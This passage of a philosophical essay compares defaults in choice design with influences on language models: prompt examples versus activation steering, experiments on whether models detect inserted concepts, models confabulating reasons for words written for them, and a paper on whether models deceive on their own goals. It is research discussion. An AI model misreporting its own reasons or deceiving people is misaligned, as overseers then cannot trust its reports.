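A participant who had read the warning knew that somebody else's form recommended the opposite, so her own form gave her no evidence about which treatment was advisable. The default still kept more than half its effect. If the whole reduction came from the loss of the recommendation, then the recommendation accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the original effect. That figure may be too high, since a warning can also make people think harder or resist out of annoyance. The results for single treatments were also uncertain. After an advance warning, the effect was statistically significant for dialysis and for the average of all five treatments, but not for any of the other four alone.

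Effort might explain part of what remained on the first form, because participants who wanted to change an answer had to tick a new one and add their initials. It cannot explain the 11 points on the blank form in the same way. People may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent, or they may have come to prefer them. Someone who finds "comfort" already ticked may start by thinking of reasons to choose comfort, and be satisfied before she has thought of many reasons against it.

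*Default pull* (2012) reports a similar result with money. Participants divided a sum between themselves and someone else, and a default shifted what they gave by up to 17 per cent of the sum, even though it seemed to be there by accident and so to express nobody's opinion.

Levy could reply that these participants were responding to the default as if it were a recommendation, through a process that usually serves people well. He could then keep his claim about what the process is for, but he would have to concede that the nudge gave no reasons in these cases, because the warned participants knew there was no recommendation to follow. That concession is consistent with his view, since he says only that nudges *typically* give reasons. The evidence suggests that he is right about part of the effect, and that the size of that part varies between defaults.

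### Choosing for no particular reason

The rest of the effect did not necessarily take away anyone's freedom. Before asking about particular treatments, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people for their overall goal. More than three quarters chose comfort over a longer life, and neither the ticked answer nor the warning made any difference. Most participants knew what they wanted on that question. They were less sure about dialysis, where the default influenced their answers. The well-informed card players also made their own choices.

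So people seem to abandon a default when they see a good enough reason to. They remain responsive to reasons in the sense we used for Jones and Plum, and a default does not cause their choice in the narrow sense. But this shows only that a reason would have changed the choice, not that a reason produced it. If a patient finds the arguments for and against dialysis evenly balanced, something other than a reason may settle the choice, just as a shopper takes one of two identical tins because it is nearer. Hausman and Welch are right that the patient's choice then partly reflects how somebody arranged the form. It is harder to see what control over her deliberation the patient has lost, unless more thought would have led her to a different answer.

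That condition will sometimes hold. A person who ignores the donor form because she hates thinking about death might have reached a firm view if someone had made her choose. Johnson and Goldstein mention that Virginia required people to choose, and that about 24 per cent of the first million said they were undecided.

### Telling people about the default

Many critics object more to the influence being hidden than to the influence itself. In a 2011 report, a House of Lords committee argued that how covert a nudge is should be one of the main tests of whether it is defensible. The committee thought telling people directly would be best ethically, but that it was enough if a perceptive person could notice the nudge, because full disclosure might make it less effective. The philosopher Luc Bovens similarly wrote that such methods "typically work best in the dark".

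The advance directives suggest that defaults can still work when people are told a good deal about them. Bruns and colleagues (2018) found something similar in a German laboratory, where participants could give part of their payment to climate protection. A high default increased contributions, and it worked about as well when participants were told that it might influence them, what its purpose was, or both. Disclosure may even help if people approve of the purpose. Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017) argue in *Choice architecture 2.0* that people facing a choice often try to work out the beliefs and intentions of whoever designed it.

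Some philosophers argue that a nudge is permissible only if it is open, because people must be able to resist it easily and cannot resist what they are unaware of. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (2023) rejects this argument. The results for the question about overall goals give a reason to agree. Participants who had read no warning were no more swayed by the pre-ticked answer than those who had, because they already had a view and chose the answer that matched it. Likewise, a person with a settled objection to organ donation can leave the register without having heard of default effects, provided she knows that she is on it.

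## A language model given evidence and a language model altered inside

A ticked box seems to influence people partly by recommending an answer and partly in some other way. The two effects are hard to separate because nobody can adjust a person's inclinations directly without changing anything else. Researchers can come much closer to doing this with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Unlike in the chatbot suits, the model here is the one being influenced.

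A language model takes in text and calculates how probable each possible next word is. It does this in a series of layers, each producing long lists of numbers, called activations, that feed into the next layer. The model's weights, which are set during training, control the whole calculation and stay the same while people use the model.

One way to change what the model says is to put something in its prompt, such as an argument, an instruction or some sample answers. Another is to add numbers to its activations partway through the calculation, which researchers call steering. They typically find these numbers by running the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtracting the average activations for the gloomy texts from the average for the cheerful ones. Adding the resulting list of numbers, or vector, should make the model's replies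 more cheerful whatever the user asks about.

Giving a language model evidence in a prompt seems similar to Anna telling Ben about the trains, and altering its activations directly seems similar to the neuroscientists pressing Plum's button. Both methods change the activations, just as Anna's announcement changed something in Ben's brain. If the two methods differ in a way that matters, it can't be because only one of them changes the model internally.

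### Adding up the odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a single formula for both methods. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and five personas, such as a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest, so the model could not match the persona just by always answering "yes".

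Before the test question, the researchers put up to 128 other questions in the prompt, each with the answer that fit the persona, as if the model had already given it. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona at different strengths. They then recorded the probability the model gave to the fitting answer to the test question.

The formula uses log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

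log-odds of the persona = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting value, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ measure how much the steering and the examples count, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence and the steering as a change in the *prior*, the odds before any evidence. Their reason for treating steering this way is that it adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

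The table gives the log-odds for the invented values b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with the probability of the fitting answer in brackets. With these values, the last term is the square root of N.

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) |
| 4 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 16 | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| 36 | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) |

With no examples and no steering, the odds against the persona are about 55 to 1. Steering adds 2 to the log-odds, which cuts the odds to about 7 to 1, and four examples have the same effect. The unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach 50 per cent, and the steered one needs four. If the researchers steered the model equally strongly in the other direction, it would need 36. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by 10 points at first but by 38 points near the middle, where a small change in either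 influence can abruptly change the model's answers.

The real results fitted the formula closely. The researchers held back a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with what the model did, and the formula did about as well on two other small models and a larger Llama. It also worked on a task in which the model had to learn to label financial news with the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" when their meanings had been swapped. The test was fairly easy, since most of the missing strengths lay between others used for the fit, and all the results were averages over many sets of examples. The formula also has limits, since very strong steering drove the answers towards 50 per cent even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect in one other model.

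### Are the examples reasons?

Steering fits the idea of causing without giving reasons quite well. The vector carries no information about the question, and it pushes the answer the same way whatever the question is. But the answer can still depend on other things. When the researchers steered the model moderately away from a persona, enough examples still brought the persona out. The model is like Plum, who can still respond to some reasons after the button is pressed. Under extreme steering the examples hardly mattered, which is closer to the case of the patients whose limbs moved when surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex.

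It is less clear that the examples give reasons. Thirty answers from a character who finds life meaningless are evidence about what sort of answer the prompt calls for, much as an actor learns from the first pages of a script what sort of part she has, but they are no reason to think that life is meaningless. This is clearest in the financial news task, where the only reason to use the swapped labels was that the examples used them. To compare steering with argument, one would have to put good and bad arguments of similar length in the prompt and test whether the good ones had more effect.

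The formula's fit does not show that the model has beliefs either, because any process in which the two influences add up this way would fit equally well. One also cannot tell from the total how it came about, just as the same 25 could represent a bribe, a threat or an argument to the mayor. To find out whether a push of 2 came from the prompt or from a vector, one has to examine the model or change the prompt and see what happens.

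### Detecting an inserted concept

Penfield's patient knew that he had not moved his own hand, but Plum has no sign that somebody has interfered with him. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect such interference. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he mainly studied. He told Claude that he could insert "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make the vector he inserted for a word such as "dust", he asked Claude to talk about dust, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average activations for other words.

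Opus 4.1, one of the most capable models Lindsey tested, detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time, at the best layer and strength. A reply counted only if the model reported the insertion before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from what it had just written. When he inserted nothing, the standard Claude models never reported an insertion in 100 trials. The vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions, so they were not just making it more agreeable.

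Most insertions went undetected, however. Weak ones often produced no report, and strong ones could take over the reply or make it incoherent. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", the model in one reply denied that there was any inserted thought and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining the experiment, two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

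Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main test with 821 concepts on two of the largest downloadable models, a Qwen and a Llama. At the best layers, Qwen reported an insertion in 54 per cent of its usable replies and Llama in 32 per cent, and neither reported one when nothing had been inserted. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 13 per cent. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, and at many layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the researchers stopped steering before it began to answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and identify the concept in some other way.

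Even this modest conclusion depends on the choice of layer. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an insertion in *another* model as in themselves. At one of the better settings, inserting a concept led Qwen to say, in 29 per cent of replies, that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald answer that at the better layers such false claims were always less common than reports of an insertion.

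Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, compared the two kinds of influence. On some trials they inserted a concept into the activations, and on others they only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Two of their models could distinguish an insertion from an ordinary trial, but they often reported an insertion when only the prompt had changed. When the models could also answer that the text had been manipulated, one did little better than chance and the other tended to answer that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that success in Lindsey's test may show only a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

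This is a serious objection to calling the ability introspection. Lindsey had found that Claude could often repeat a sentence word for word and also name a concept he had inserted while it read the sentence. But it is easier for a model to keep a text and an inserted concept apart than to work out whether a text or an insertion has made its state unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models in this way, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the difference.

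In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected insertions under a wide range of prompts without false alarms. They attribute this ability largely to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. However, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a Llama model a document in favour of introspection cut its accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, while similar information helped a Qwen model.

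Evidence and steering still differ. A person may be unable to tell whether bad news or a new medicine has made her gloomy, but only the news gives her something to be gloomy about. The experiments do show that we can't rely on a model's reports to determine which kind of influence affected it.

### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model would accept someone else's words as its own. He showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was an accident.

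In other trials Lindsey inserted the vector for the same word while Claude was reading the sentence, before the false reply. Claude was then less likely to disown the word, and it sometimes made up a story about why the word had come to mind. Inserting the vector for a different word did not have this effect, and neither did inserting the right vector only after the reply.

Whether Claude disowned "bread" must have depended partly on its earlier activations, and not only on how well the word fit the conversation, because the conversation was the same in both kinds of trial. Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word against what it had been preparing to say. If so, the model has something that plays one of the roles of an intention, although this may be only a prediction of the next word.

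Lindsey wrote the word in every case, so Claude was right to disown it. When Claude accepted the word and gave a reason for saying "bread", it was explaining something it had not done. The patients made a similar mistake when surgeons stimulated their parietal cortex and they reported movements they had not made. A model's account of why it said something is therefore poor evidence of its actual reason.

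### Does a model act for reasons?

If a model can't act for reasons at all, then a good argument in its prompt and a vector added to its activations are just two causes of its output. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test that a machine could pass. The test is whether we need to view the system as an agent with choices in order to explain what it does, not whether it has a mysterious property, runs an algorithm that leaves the outcome open, or is unpredictable. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, gives his three conditions for free will as intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

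The philosopher Frank Martela applied similar conditions in 2025 to two agents that run on language models. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he found that they have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions. List and Martela both use "free will" in a functional sense, which concerns how a system works and not whether it is conscious. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites evidence that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume the robots are conscious. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "free will", but it doesn't show that responding to a reason requires consciousness.

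However, establishing that a model has functional free will would not show which influences leave it intact. Suppose the best explanation of a model's behaviour is that it wants to finish a task and chooses among ways to do it. Someone could steer it towards a different goal, and the best explanation might then be that it wants something else and chooses among ways to get it. Similarly, Plum still looks like an agent after the neuroscientists press the button.

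*Against Coercion* (2026) applies Fischer and Ravizza's theory to AI. It holds that weak responsiveness to reasons is enough, and that current models arguably have some of it. That seems plausible. If a user asks for a recipe and then mentions a guest's nut allergy, the model will usually leave out the nuts, and the allergy is a reason to do so. By contrast, the examples in Bigelow's experiments show only that a model can follow a pattern.

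In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide a language model's output. He holds that a learned mapping from inputs to probabilities can fully describe what the model does. A model often picks its next word at random according to these probabilities, and Keshet argues that this randomness does not amount to choice. List could accept the point about randomness, since his test does not require an indeterministic algorithm.

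The rest of the argument is less convincing. Even if all influence on a model is causal, talk of reasons may be more than our way of describing that influence. A complete description of the physical events in Ben's brain would not mention the last train, but he still took the bus because there were no more trains. If Davidson is right that a reason can be a cause under another description, we can't rule out reasons by giving a causal description. Someone who rules them out for the model has to point to a further difference between it and Ben.

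Keshet thinks that moral responsibility requires an agent who owns what it says as a commitment, and that a model's apparent meanings and purposes are derived, not its own. If Ben promises to take the bus and doesn't, he has to answer for it the next day. Keshet's view may well give us a reason not to blame a language model for what it says. But a small child who can't yet make a binding promise can still put on a coat because it is cold, so acting for a reason seems to require less than Keshet demands for responsibility.

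*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whose goals a model acts on. It uses Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting for that reason, and says that a system has agency only if its behaviour comes from an objective of its own. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal and it deceives someone, the instruction can explain the deception, so we need not suppose that the model has a goal of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception settles whether the model acted on its own goal.

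This justifies caution about experiments in which researchers supply the goal, but someone can still act for a reason that came from outside. For example, Jimmy had no reason to wiggle his ears until someone offered him a dollar.

In one experiment, Lindsey asked Claude to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Claude's activations represented the word more strongly than when he told it not to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had almost the same effect as the instruction to do so. Lindsey suspects that both prompts mark the word as worth attending to, but Claude might instead be responding to the incentive. To test this, one could promise a larger reward for one word than for another and see whether Claude's activations represent that word more strongly.

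### Explaining the rules in training

Training is a third way to influence a model. A prompt works only while it is in the input, and steering affects only calculations made while the vector is applied or afterwards. Training changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, an 84-page document that describes the values it wants Claude to have. Its primary audience is Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does include. It also explains why there are some things Claude should never do, because it wants Claude to understand the reasoning and "ideally agree" with it.

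Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* gives a practical argument for this approach. To exercise good judgment in new situations, a model has to apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules. Anthropic has come to believe that a model therefore needs to understand why people want it to behave in certain ways.

Claude's constitution explains its rules, which seems to give Claude reasons to follow them. But Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce artificial training data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Training on these rankings makes the preferred kind of response more probable, and it can do this even if the explanation behind a ranking is bad or the model never accepted it. So if Claude later says that it agrees with the constitution, this does not show that the arguments persuaded it. Enough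 training could probably have made it say the same about worse arguments.

Raising a child involves a similar mixture. Parents explain why she should tell the truth, but they also praise and scold her long before she can follow the explanation. As an adult she may still be honest for good reasons, and we can check by seeing how she handles cases her parents never discussed. Pereboom would say that this upbringing brings her closer to the Plum whose community trained him to be selfish. But that Plum could hear an argument against selfishness and be moved by it, whether or not his training worked by argument.

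Researchers could study training in the same way. They could train one model on rules with good explanations, a second on the rules alone, and a third on the rules with irrelevant explanations of the same length. If only the first did well in situations that the rules did not cover, the content of the explanations would have made the difference. This would support Anthropic's view that explanations help a model generalise, but it would not show that the model had weighed the explanations and decided to accept them, since training might have given it both the principles and the disposition to agree with them.
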